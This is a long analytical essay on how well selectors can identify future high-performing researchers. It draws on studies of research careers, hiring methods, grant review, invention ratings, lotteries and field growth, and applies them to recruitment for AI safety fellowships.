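Once people are doing research, their rank among their peers changes slowly. In *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, Kwiek and Szymula followed 320,564 scientists from 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked the scientists by productivity within their disciplines at three stages: five to 14 years after their first publication, 15 to 24 years after it, and in 2019–2023. About half of those in the top tenth at one stage were also there at the next, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Moves between the bottom and top tenths happened in at most 1% of cases.

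The early and later groups here are the same size, so if half of the early top performers stay on top, half of the later top performers must have been there before. About 6% of scientists outside the top tenth join it at the next stage, and few of them come from the very bottom. Under the bell-curve model, this much stability corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74 between one stage and the next.

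That correlation is higher than most selectors could hope for, but the sample is favourable because it includes only people who were still publishing in 2023. The measure also weights papers by journal prestige and gives every co-author full credit, so part of the stability may reflect cumulative advantage rather than lasting ability.

Studies over shorter periods give similar figures. Kwiek and Szymula describe a study of 497 French physicists in which 66% of the most productive quarter kept that position between 1986 and 1997. Another study followed 2,883 top Italian scientists through three consecutive four-year periods. About 55% stayed at the top for two periods, but only 35% did for all three. A funder who renewed grants solely on past rank would have been backing many people who were no longer at the top eight years later.

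Citations in the first few years of a career also help predict later ones. *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023) used the records of more than five million authors in 57 disciplines. It ranked authors who started in the same year by citations to the papers from their first five years, then by citations to the papers from their next five. Most authors stayed in the same tenth or moved to a neighbouring one. Those at the top and bottom moved less than a simple model of random movement predicted, and the difference was about twice as large at the top.

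Sun and colleagues included only the roughly 20% of authors who published in both periods, so their results can't show how often promising beginners leave research. They also found more mobility among authors who started in 2008 than among those who started in 1986, so an early lead has become a somewhat less reliable sign of a later one.

This evidence favours a narrow search when a programme is choosing among people with several years of research behind them. A senior fellowship can reasonably concentrate on those with the best records and pay less attention to researchers who have published little after ten years in the same discipline. But most applicants for a first fellowship do not have years of research to be judged on.

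### Early citations that reflect gaming

A fast start can also come from manipulation. *Common patterns found among scientists with remarkable early-career citation success* (2025) describes John Ioannidis's search for scientists who became top-cited within eight years of their first publication. Their number increased between 2017 and 2023. He then looked closely at 59 who became top-cited within five years. They tended to cite themselves heavily and to be top-cited only when self-citations were counted. Many also had papers retracted, usually long after they became top-cited.

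Ioannidis describes these early-success scientists as a mixture of some of the very best and some of the very worst. Artificial intelligence was one of the four fields in which they were most common, so a programme that recruits from AI research can't take a rapid rise in citations as proof of talent. Excluding self-citations is an easy first check, but it won't catch every problem, and retractions usually come too late to help with selection.

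Innocent explanations are also possible. Anyone who enters a fast-growing field early gains citations as it grows, and one large collaboration can raise the citation counts of dozens of junior co-authors. The 59 scientists were also more likely to work in less developed countries. Ioannidis warns against treating that as a sign of fraud, since outstanding researchers often come from these countries and already face disadvantages. A programme that discounted all their records would turn away the kind of people Agarwal and Gaule found mathematics was losing.

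### Applying the results to AI safety

Mathematics suits early testing unusually well because Olympiad and research problems both require proofs. Agarwal and Gaule could also compare scores from 20 years of contests with later careers. AI safety has no equivalent test, and most of its researchers entered the field too recently for a 25-year follow-up. Mathematical talent should help with the more theoretical parts of alignment, but nobody has shown how well an Olympiad score predicts whether someone can choose a useful safety problem or design a good experiment.

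The case for a narrow search is therefore somewhat weaker in AI safety. The Olympiad study, the precocious-youth study and the career records all describe fields with established measures of success, and a new field's measures probably have lower validity. If the correlation in the athletics example were 0.3 instead of 0.67, the 900 highest-ranked juniors would include about 30 of the 600 future internationals, not 162. People outside the selected group would matter more, but recruiters would have to find them with the same weak measure.

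AI safety programmes can use evidence from older fields, though. Someone who has won an Olympiad medal, written widely used software or done original work in physics has already passed a demanding test, even without having studied AI safety. Looking for such people in countries and professions that the field rarely reaches would widen the search without relying on a new, unproven test. It would still miss people whose earlier work never showed their ability for safety research, and a programme could find them only by letting them try it.

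Because some people develop late, programmes have reason to accept repeat applications. The athletics records show how many eventual successes an early cut-off excludes, and rejected applicants to a safety fellowship may have new work to show a year later. Reading a second application takes far fewer resources than providing a fellowship place, so a programme can correct some mistaken rejections without admitting more people in the first round.

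## How well judges pick future high performers

Judges usually do better than chance, but they are much less reliable at telling which of two good candidates will achieve more. The best evidence comes from comparing judges' scores with what candidates later did. In several of these comparisons, judges recognised weak candidates and a few outstanding ones, but their ranking of the rest only slightly predicted later performance.

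### Interviews, tests and work samples

Personnel psychologists have measured the validity of common hiring methods many times, mostly against supervisors' ratings of job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare a widely cited 1998 summary of these results with their own 2022 re-estimates. The last column of the table converts the newer figures into a simpler measure, assuming scores and performance both follow bell curves.

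| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Chance that an above-average scorer performs above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

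Most of the estimates fell because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction among people already hired. The correction depends on how much more applicants' scores vary than employees' scores. Few studies report this, and most of those that do tested applicants and used the scores to choose among them. Earlier researchers applied the correction from these few studies to all the others. But in about 80% of studies, the people tested already worked for the employer and had mostly been hired on other grounds. Their scores probably vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so they need little correction.

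The estimated validity of ability tests depends heavily on the size of the correction. If applicants' scores vary 50% more than employees' scores, a measured validity of 0.31 implies a true validity of 0.44. If applicants' scores vary only 6% more, the implied true validity is 0.33.

These two percentages come from the dispute that followed. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) defended the older estimate for ability tests, which relied on John Hunter's analysis of US Employment Service records. Hunter had put the difference in spread at about 50%. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues) applied his method to newer records of about 38,000 people and got 6%. Other researchers' figures from Hunter's older records imply about 16%, which would put the validity of ability tests at 0.35. The reply is fairly convincing, but several of the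 critics continued the dispute in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

Cognitive ability tests may also have become less useful for predicting job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts their validity at 0.22 in studies from this century. One possible reason is that supervisors now give more weight to teamwork, which depends less on cognitive ability.

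Methods that resemble the job predict performance best. In a work sample, candidates do part of the real work, and in a structured interview, everyone answers the same planned questions. But work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills, which many applicants to a first fellowship lack. Ability tests have long been good at predicting how much people learn in training, which matters more for beginners. However, Sackett and colleagues had not yet rechecked those results for the same error.

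The validity of structured interviews also varies widely between employers, from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so a programme can't assume that its own interviews are as good as the average. Combining methods raises validity. Sackett and colleagues calculate 0.61 for six methods together, and 0.56 without the ability test. In the example of the programme with 3,000 applicants, a validity of 0.3 is therefore roughly what a single work sample would give, and 0.6 is what an unusually thorough process might achieve. Both figures may be too optimistic for research, because a supervisor's rating is easier to predict than the impact of someone's work ten years later.

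### Reviewers of research grants

Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists score the proposals, and NIH turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is best and 100 is worst. Li and Agha compared grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar publications, past funding and institutions. Grants with scores about ten points worse produced 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year. Reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

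*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Even among grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

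Both results can be right because Li and Agha measured the average difference between groups of grants, while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores predict a single grant's outcome. The average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before adjustments, a score ten points worse went with 19% fewer citations. That difference of about 54 citations is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, so the correlation is about 0.09. Squaring it gives the share of variation that scores explain, which is roughly the 1% that Fang and colleagues found.

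The weak correlation of 0.09 among the top fifth of proposals understates how well reviewers can predict results, because it leaves out the proposals they rejected. If scores are as informative across the whole pool as they are within the top fifth, the correlation among all proposals is about 0.19, which is about as good as an unstructured interview. Nobody can check this estimate directly, because the rejected proposals didn't get the money they needed to produce results.

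Fang and colleagues also conclude that grants with scores between 3 and 20 are indistinguishable, which is too strong. They estimate that each point corresponds to a difference of 9.6 citations on average, which adds up to more than 160 citations between a score of 3 and a score of 20. Comparing neighbouring scores would miss this trend. Even with roughly 4,900 grants at each score, citations vary so much that chance alone would typically shift the difference between two neighbouring scores by about 12 citations.

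Grants with the very best scores, 2 or better, received significantly more citations than the rest. Li and Agha found that a grant scored near zero produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one scored near 10, which is as many such papers as the average grant produces. The difference between grants scored 20 and 30 was only 0.0004. Reviewers' scores were therefore most informative about exceptional work, which matters most if impact is heavy-tailed.

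The panels also missed some good proposals. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and NIH probably funded most of them as exceptions to the ranking. These grants did better than their scores suggested. A fellowship could copy this by letting a mentor accept an applicant whom the committee would reject, as long as exceptions are rare enough that the mentor chooses carefully.

### Doctoral students and research fellows

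Selectors of young researchers have less evidence to judge by, because a student has no grant proposal and often no publications. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) compared the applications of 280 students who entered a doctoral programme at the University of North Carolina with the number of papers they later published as first author. Students who published several such papers had received stronger ratings from their recommenders than students who published none. Test scores, grades, earlier research experience and interview ratings didn't distinguish the productive students from the others.

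The sample included only admitted students, so range restriction may have hidden the value of grades and test scores. But the admissions committee had also read the students' recommendation letters, and the letters still predicted who would publish. Letter writers have often watched the applicant do research for months, so a good letter is evidence of how well the applicant has already done research.

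Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008) avoided this problem by following rejected applicants too. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* covers two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization. One gave fellowships to 130 of 668 applicants who had recently finished their doctorates, and the other chose 39 of 297 young group leaders. In both, the successful applicants later published more and received more citations than the rejected ones. But Bornmann and colleagues judged that between 26% and 48% of the decisions were mistakes, in which the committee had either overestimated someone it accepted or underestimated someone it rejected.

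These committees chose among people with doctorates and some publications, so those selecting beginners for a fellowship would probably make more mistakes. The committees may also have been less accurate than the comparison suggests, since the fellowship's money and prestige could have improved the winners' later records.

### Inventors who ignored advice to stop

A selector's forecasts are hard to check when rejection prevents people from trying. Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program is an exception because it only gave advice. For a small fee, its analysts spent five to seven hours rating an invention on 37 features, then graded it from A (recommended for development) to E (stop). About half of the inventors who received a D went ahead anyway, according to *Commercializing Inventions* (Cummer, 1998), a report by the head of the centre that ran the programme.

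The table shows how many inventions with each grade ever went on sale. It combines Cummer's figures with two later samples from Åstebro and Koehler's *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (2007).

| Grade | Clients from 1977–1993 (Cummer) | Clients from 1989–1993 (Åstebro and Koehler) | Clients from 1994–2001 (Åstebro and Koehler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% of 24 | 71% of 28 | 0% of 2 |
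| B | 11% of 45 | 24% of 38 | 17% of 36 |
| C | 16% of 204 | 20% of 82 | 21% of 38 |
| D | 4% of 657 | 4% of 341 | 7% of 383 |
| E | 2% of 163 | 1% of 70 | 0% of 6 |

The analysts were good at separating promising inventions from poor ones. In Cummer's figures, 16% of inventions graded A, B or C reached the market, compared with fewer than 4% of those graded D or E. Part of this gap exists because many inventors followed the advice to stop. Among inventors who went ahead, the rates were about 20% and 7.5%, so inventions with good grades were still nearly three times as likely to reach the market.

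The results for the top grade are less certain. The 1977–1993 and 1989–1993 samples cover some of the same years, but the proportion of A-rated inventions that sold is 25% in one and 71% in the other. The researchers may have grouped the programme's changing rating scales differently. It would be risky to conclude from the 71% alone that the analysts could pick out the very best inventions.

In two of the three samples, inventions that analysts graded B reached the market no more often than those graded C, but the B grades were more informative about profits. Among inventions that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those graded A or B and −13% for those graded C. A crude measure of success can therefore make selectors look unable to rank good candidates. A training programme that counts only whether its fellows found jobs in AI safety could underestimate its selectors in this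 way.

The analysts were also overconfident. Åstebro and Koehler treated grades A to C as predictions of success, and 103 of the 148 inventions with those grades in the 1989–1993 sample never sold. The two argue that the analysts compared each invention with a few similar ones and paid too little attention to how rarely inventions succeed. The programme also seldom heard what happened to its clients. Fellowships that don't follow up the people they reject have the same problem, so their selectors may become confident in untested rankings.

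A simple rule can often match expert judgement. Astebro and Elhedhli, in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, counted each invention's good and bad features separately and correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in later data, although predicting failure every time would have been right for 91% of the clients from 1994 to 2001. A comparison of 51 venture capitalists with a formula that gave every factor equal weight provides stronger evidence. The venture capitalists' accuracy in predicting the success of young companies averaged between 17% and 40%, depending on the information they had, while the formula's accuracy was 60%. Selectors could score a few relevant qualities separately, add up the scores, and discuss only the cases in which the total seems wrong.

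### Minimum standards, more places and lotteries

The results for grant reviewers and invention analysts both suggest sorting applications into three groups. Selectors would reject those below a minimum standard and immediately accept the few that are clearly outstanding. Ranking the large group in between takes the most effort and yields the least information, so selectors could instead admit more of these applicants, choose among them by lottery or give them short trials.

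Adding places makes sense only if people in the middle group are worth admitting. When selectors can't rank that group, the next applicant is probably about as good as the last one accepted. If the last few fellows accepted were clearly worth their cost, the next few probably would be too. If they weren't, the difficulty of ranking applicants is no reason to admit more. Programmes therefore need to know what fellows near the cut-off achieved.

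Fang and colleagues recommend a lottery for grants. Reviewers would identify the best 20% of proposals, and the funder would choose among these at random or according to its priorities. *Research Funding* uses the same evidence to argue for such a "modified lottery", and describes reviewers' predictions among the top proposals as barely better than chance.

But a lottery would lose more than this description suggests. Suppose a funder can afford half of the proposals in the top fifth. If it funds the better-scored half, their average score is about 5. If it draws lots, the average is about 10. At 9.6 citations per point, the lottery loses 48 citations per grant, or 16% of what an average grant receives. Li and Agha's estimate, adjusted for field and year, implies a loss of about 10%. That might be acceptable if the lottery saved reviewers a great deal of work, but less so if it included proposals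 with scores of 0 to 2, where reviewers' judgements are most useful.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for these grants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% disagreed. Only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant. Several said they supported drawing lots once reviewers had removed ineligible proposals and funded the outstanding ones. Most applicants spent as much time on their applications as they would have without a lottery.

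The survey measured whether applicants would tolerate a lottery, not whether it funded better research. A lottery can help answer that kind of question because only chance separates winners from losers. If a fellowship drew lots among applicants near its cut-off and followed everyone for five years, it could estimate what a marginal place adds. With heavy-tailed results, one exceptional person could dominate either group's results, so the fellowship would probably need to combine several rounds or look at more common outcomes, such as whether people were still doing research.

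### What investors did when trials became cheaper

A short trial costs more than a lottery but gives selectors new information. Venture capitalists use such trials when they fund a company in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) studied what happened when the early stages became cheaper in *Cost of experimentation and the evolution of venture capital*. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing over the internet, so a new software company no longer had to buy its own servers before testing an idea.

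Investors responded by giving small amounts of money to more companies in the sectors that benefited. They supervised these companies less closely and were more likely to abandon them after the first round. Ewens and colleagues call this approach "spray and pray", although the name omits the role of early testing. Investors could afford to back more doubtful companies because they learned a lot from an inexpensive first test about which ones deserved more money.

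This is good evidence that selectors take more chances when trials are cheap and informative, as the calculations about trial places predict, but it doesn't show that society gained from every extra company. Investment also shifted towards ideas that could be tested quickly, and complex technologies received a smaller share. A three-month fellowship could have a similar effect on AI safety. Someone who runs a neat experiment may look more promising than someone working on a theoretical problem that needs two years, even if the theory would matter more in the end.

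Being dropped after a trial also harms people more than companies. An investor can stop funding a company and write off a small sum, while a fellow who isn't kept on may have left a job or moved to another country. Part-time and remote trials reduce this harm and would let programmes try people who can't risk a full-time place.

### Applications written with AI

Most of the evidence so far dates from before applicants could have an AI system write for them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what has changed on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs, by measuring how closely each written proposal was tailored to the job. Before AI writing tools appeared, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored proposals, because tailoring took effort and able workers were more likely to make that effort. After the tools appeared, employers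 no longer paid extra for these workers.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are simulated results, and a fellowship has evidence that many employers on the site lack, such as references and interviews. But the results show that AI can harm strong applicants even if it helps everyone write equally well.

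For AI safety programmes, this makes the personal statement weaker evidence, and probably also the take-home task, which AI can now often complete. Selectors could replace them with supervised work samples and structured interviews in which applicants explain their choices and respond to new results. They could also let applicants use AI and judge how well they direct and check it, since researchers now work that way. Nobody knows yet whether such tests would be as valid as the older work samples. AI also makes applications easier to write, so programmes may receive more of them and have less time to assess each one.

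## What happens when leading scientists leave or a field grows

Finding future leaders helps a field only if they achieve things that others would not have. Citation records can't show whether they do, because cumulative advantage may give leading scientists the credit for discoveries that somebody else would soon have made. Several economists have therefore studied events that suddenly removed scientists from a field or brought new ones in. They found that leading scientists help their collaborators and students, but that when a leading scientist dies, outsiders can replace much of what the field loses. Newcomers to a field with few free posts may displace people who already work there.

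### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. Because the deaths were unexpected, they approximate an experiment that removes leaders from research networks at random. The study followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors at American medical schools and compared nearly all of them with co-authors of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on career age and earlier trend in output.

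After a star scientist died, their co-authors' yearly output, weighted by journal prominence, fell by about 8%. Part of this loss was papers they would have written with the star, but their other work also fell by about 5% and never recovered. The average star had 47 co-authors, so the combined loss in this other work was about as much as two or three of them produced without the star.

A star might help collaborators by giving them ideas or by getting them grants and introductions. If stars only provided access to money, that money would mostly go to other scientists when a star died, and science as a whole would lose little. The evidence suggests that ideas matter more. Co-authors lost no more output when the star had served on a government funding panel or had been especially well connected. But going by the coefficients in Azoulay and colleagues' paper, the quarter of co-authors whose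 topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6.5% for the rest. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference. The researchers could not test every kind of favour, such as putting in a word with a journal editor.

The study covered only collaborators, who had the most to lose. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at everyone else working on the same problems. It took 452 stars who had died, some after long illnesses, and used a public database's measure of similarity between papers to define 3,076 small subfields around the stars' recent work. It compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

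Papers by the stars' collaborators fell by 20.7% in these subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although chance could explain an increase of that size. The growth among non-collaborators came almost entirely from papers that later received many citations.

| Citation rank among all biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
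|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the new authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas and seldom built on the star's papers. The stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a government funding panel and only three had edited a journal. Entry rose by 13% where the star had been in the more cited half and by only 4% elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders hesitate to challenge a prominent star.

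Azoulay and colleagues believe that stars' contributions over a whole career are probably positive, and their results don't show that science is better off without stars. The counts exclude the stars' own papers, so they miss the discoveries the stars would still have made. The outsiders had moved from other topics, so they wrote no more papers in total than before. Some of their citations might otherwise have gone to the star's next papers. The growth was also largest where the star's work had already been losing momentum.

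Together, the two studies suggest that close collaborators struggle to replace a leading scientist, while a field can do so more easily. The studies also give a reason to value newcomers with different ideas, even in a field that already has outstanding people.

### The dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most professors were civil servants, and within two years German universities lost 18.3% of their mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half of their staff, while others lost nobody. The losses depended on whom a department employed, not on how promising its students were.

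In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these losses to study people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised a student's chance of publishing their dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and their chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations per student, compared with an average of about 11.

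The best German mathematics students commonly moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, so supervision mattered even among highly selected students. Famous professors may have helped partly through their contacts, which would explain the effect on professorships better than the effect on dissertations.

Established scientists didn't depend on their departments in the same way. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany and found that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, didn't lower their output. An earlier version of the paper reports that good co-authors raised professors' output considerably. These findings fit the American result, in which the loss of a star harmed people who worked on the star's topics but did no extra harm to those in the same building.

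Whole departments nevertheless suffered for decades. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the loss of scientists with wartime damage to university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists did far more damage than dismissing others, because stars attract other successful scientists.

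Losing a star can hurt a department without hurting its field. If good researchers who would have joined a star in Göttingen went to another university instead, mathematics as a whole may not have declined. An AI safety organisation can therefore have excellent reasons to compete for a star even when the field would gain little from the move. An LSE article on the study also warns that science relies much more on expensive equipment now than it did in the 1930s. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that researchers have studied equipment much less than talent. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably computing power, and a talented recruit without enough of it may achieve little.

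### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematics gained many highly accomplished people almost at once. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's 2012 summary of the research. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some topics and less active in others, so Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* could compare Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' work to Americans whose work did not.

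The Americans whose work overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive after 1992. More of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing, and they became less likely to write exceptionally successful ("home run") papers. The Soviet mathematicians' work made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much.

This result is evidence against the idea that a field grows in proportion to its recruits. The newcomers were trained and able, but they seem largely to have displaced others. The most likely explanation is that the number of university posts and of pages in leading journals stayed about the same. Under those limits, more talent leads to more competition, and some capable people leave. The limits also make a real gain hard to measure, because a journal with a fixed number of pages can publish better papers but not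 more of them.

Two differences make the result less discouraging for AI safety. The Soviet mathematicians were already working in their field before they moved, so they added few people to it worldwide, whereas many recruits to AI safety would otherwise work on something else. Funders can also create more posts as the field grows. If they train more people without adding posts, or without enough mentors, displacement becomes more likely.

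### Whether progress rests on ordinary contributors

The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that even if exceptional scientists make the important discoveries, they depend on a much larger body of ordinary research. The opposing view, named after Isaac Newton, who wrote of standing on the shoulders of giants, is that they build mainly on the work of other exceptional scientists.

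If the Ortega hypothesis is right, a field benefits from ordinary recruits even when none of them turns out to be exceptional. EASE's *A bibliometric investigation of the Ortega hypothesis* (2010) observes that whether the hypothesis is right also matters to funders, who can concentrate on an elite or build up skills among researchers generally.

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the hypothesis in 1972 by checking whose work physicists cited. Leading physicists mostly cited other leading physicists. The Coles concluded that only a small minority of scientists advance their field through published research, and suggested that science might progress as fast with fewer scientists.

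Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test with papers from the life, health, physical and social sciences. The Ortega hypothesis predicts that highly cited papers cite medium-impact work as often as medium-cited papers do, while the Newton hypothesis predicts that highly cited papers rely more on earlier highly cited work. The results supported the Newton hypothesis in all four areas.

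Both tests use citations to identify the work a paper relied on, but citations are often a poor guide to this. Researchers copy references and favour prominent names, so top papers would tend to cite other top papers even if they relied heavily on obscure ones. Many ordinary contributions never appear in a reference list. For example, a researcher may save others months of work by maintaining a data set, finding an error in a colleague's draft or showing privately that an approach fails.

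The Coles' suggestion that science could manage with fewer people also assumes that a smaller profession would keep its best members, but when selection is imperfect, cutting places shuts out some exceptional people too. The Newton hypothesis therefore weakens one argument for broad recruitment, that ordinary researchers are valuable in themselves, but not the argument that selection is uncertain.

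### Attention in very large fields

Even if a field gains more exceptional people, their work might go unnoticed. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they measured how unequal the papers' citation counts were and how closely the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers matched the next year's.

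In years when researchers in a subject published more papers, its established papers received a larger share of citations and the ranking of the most cited papers changed less. New papers became less likely ever to join the most cited, and those that did rarely got there by gradually gaining readers. New papers also became less likely to disrupt earlier work, which a paper does when later authors cite it instead of what came before it.

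Some arithmetic shows how size could cause this. Suppose every researcher writes one paper a year and reads 100. In a field of 1,000 people, the average paper has 100 readers, or 10% of the field. In a field of 10,000, it still has 100 readers, but they are only 1% of the field. Many more people then have to pass on a promising idea before most researchers have heard of it. Meanwhile, researchers need some common knowledge to understand one another, and the easiest choice is the papers everybody already knows. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes a similar shortcut, in which overloaded readers compare a new paper with existing paradigms instead of judging it on its merits.

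If this is right, recruiting ten times as many people could produce ten times as many exceptional papers without changing which papers the field uses. The probability calculations in favour of a large intake depend on someone recognising the best result.

But the finding may have more to do with age than with size. Most subjects have grown over time, so their large years are also their late years. In their supplement, Chu and Evans describe how a small, new field might try many directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas that allows it to grow. They can't rule this out with their data. If so, a stable set of central papers would be a sign of success rather than a result of adding people.

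Part of the stability may also be statistical. If a paper averages 20 citations a year, its annual count will typically vary by about 4.5, or 22%, through chance alone. At an average of 2,000, the count will vary by only about 2%. Rankings in large fields would therefore change less even if readers were just as open to new work. A subject with 50,000 papers a year also contains many specialities, and the central ideas in each may be changing while researchers across the subject keep citing the same few standard methods.

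Some new work does spread in large fields. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), cites deep learning and the gene-editing tool CRISPR as examples. It argues that a small laboratory can check whether a new tool works and has good reason to use one that does, while a new theory depends more on who supports it. In AI safety, a method that visibly improves model monitoring should therefore get noticed more easily than an argument about how future systems might behave.

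### Many small grants or a few large ones

Like recruiters, funders with a fixed budget must decide how many researchers to support. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants of Canadian university researchers with their later papers and citations. Researchers with more money had more impact, but the relationship was weak, and those with large grants had less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased didn't reliably achieve more. Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, reached a similar conclusion about researchers in Quebec.

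Diminishing returns favour spreading money, but only among people of similar ability. If a researcher's number of papers rises with the square root of their funding, splitting one large grant equally among four people doubles the number of papers. The single grant is still the better choice if its holder's papers have more than twice the impact of the others'. In the Q model, a physicist at the 99th percentile would meet that condition if the others were typical. A funder should therefore spread the money unless they can identify that person.

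The Canadian studies are observational, and researchers with large grants may do more expensive kinds of work. The results support giving several established researchers moderate grants instead of giving one a very large grant. But because the studies compared people who had already won funding, they provide little evidence about applicants whom funders reject.

### Applying the results to a small, young field

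Outsiders could replace star life scientists who died partly because there were so many outsiders. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. AI safety has only a few thousand researchers, so if one leader died or left, there could be nobody able to continue a line of work. A larger field would reduce that risk. But the outsiders Azoulay and colleagues could identify were mostly established scientists from other subfields, and they could not identify beginners who never obtained a faculty post or a government grant. Their study is therefore better evidence for recruiting experienced people from machine learning and neighbouring sciences than for admitting more students.

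Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping by leading scientists can be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results. They also doubt that their findings apply to industrial research, where much work on AI safety takes place. If prominent researchers do discourage rival approaches in AI safety, a programme that assigns every newcomer to one of them would lose much of the benefit of recruiting outsiders. It could avoid this by reserving some places for people who bring their own research plans.

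The attention problem is probably less severe within AI safety, which is far smaller than the fields that worried Chu and Evans. But safety researchers also need the attention of the people who build AI systems, who work in one of the largest and fastest-growing fields in science.

None of these events brought a large group of ordinary beginners into a field, so none measures the value of an additional place. The closest evidence comes from the German doctoral students, whose careers depended heavily on the quality of their professors. If the same is true in AI safety, a programme that adds places by using weaker mentors will get less from each added place than its past results suggest, even if the new fellows are as able as the earlier ones.

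## What AI safety training programmes have recorded

AI safety programmes have published a good deal about whom they admit and where those people work afterwards, but almost nothing about what those people would have done without a place. Their figures therefore don't directly measure the value of an extra place. The most detailed records come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

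### Many applicants and some empty places

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reports that fellowships should train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and that many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a fellowship in Cape Town took ten people, about one in 100 applicants.

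These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. Someone who makes five applications, each with an independent 5% chance, has a 23% chance of at least one offer. In practice, strong applicants probably get several offers and weak ones get none.

Zurek reports that many fellowships leave places empty despite the competition. If nobody else meets their standard, adding places would achieve nothing unless they also lowered it. But reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each one, and Zurek suspects that they reject promising people for fairly random reasons. A programme could test this cheaply by giving its empty places to the best applicants it rejected and comparing them with its other fellows.

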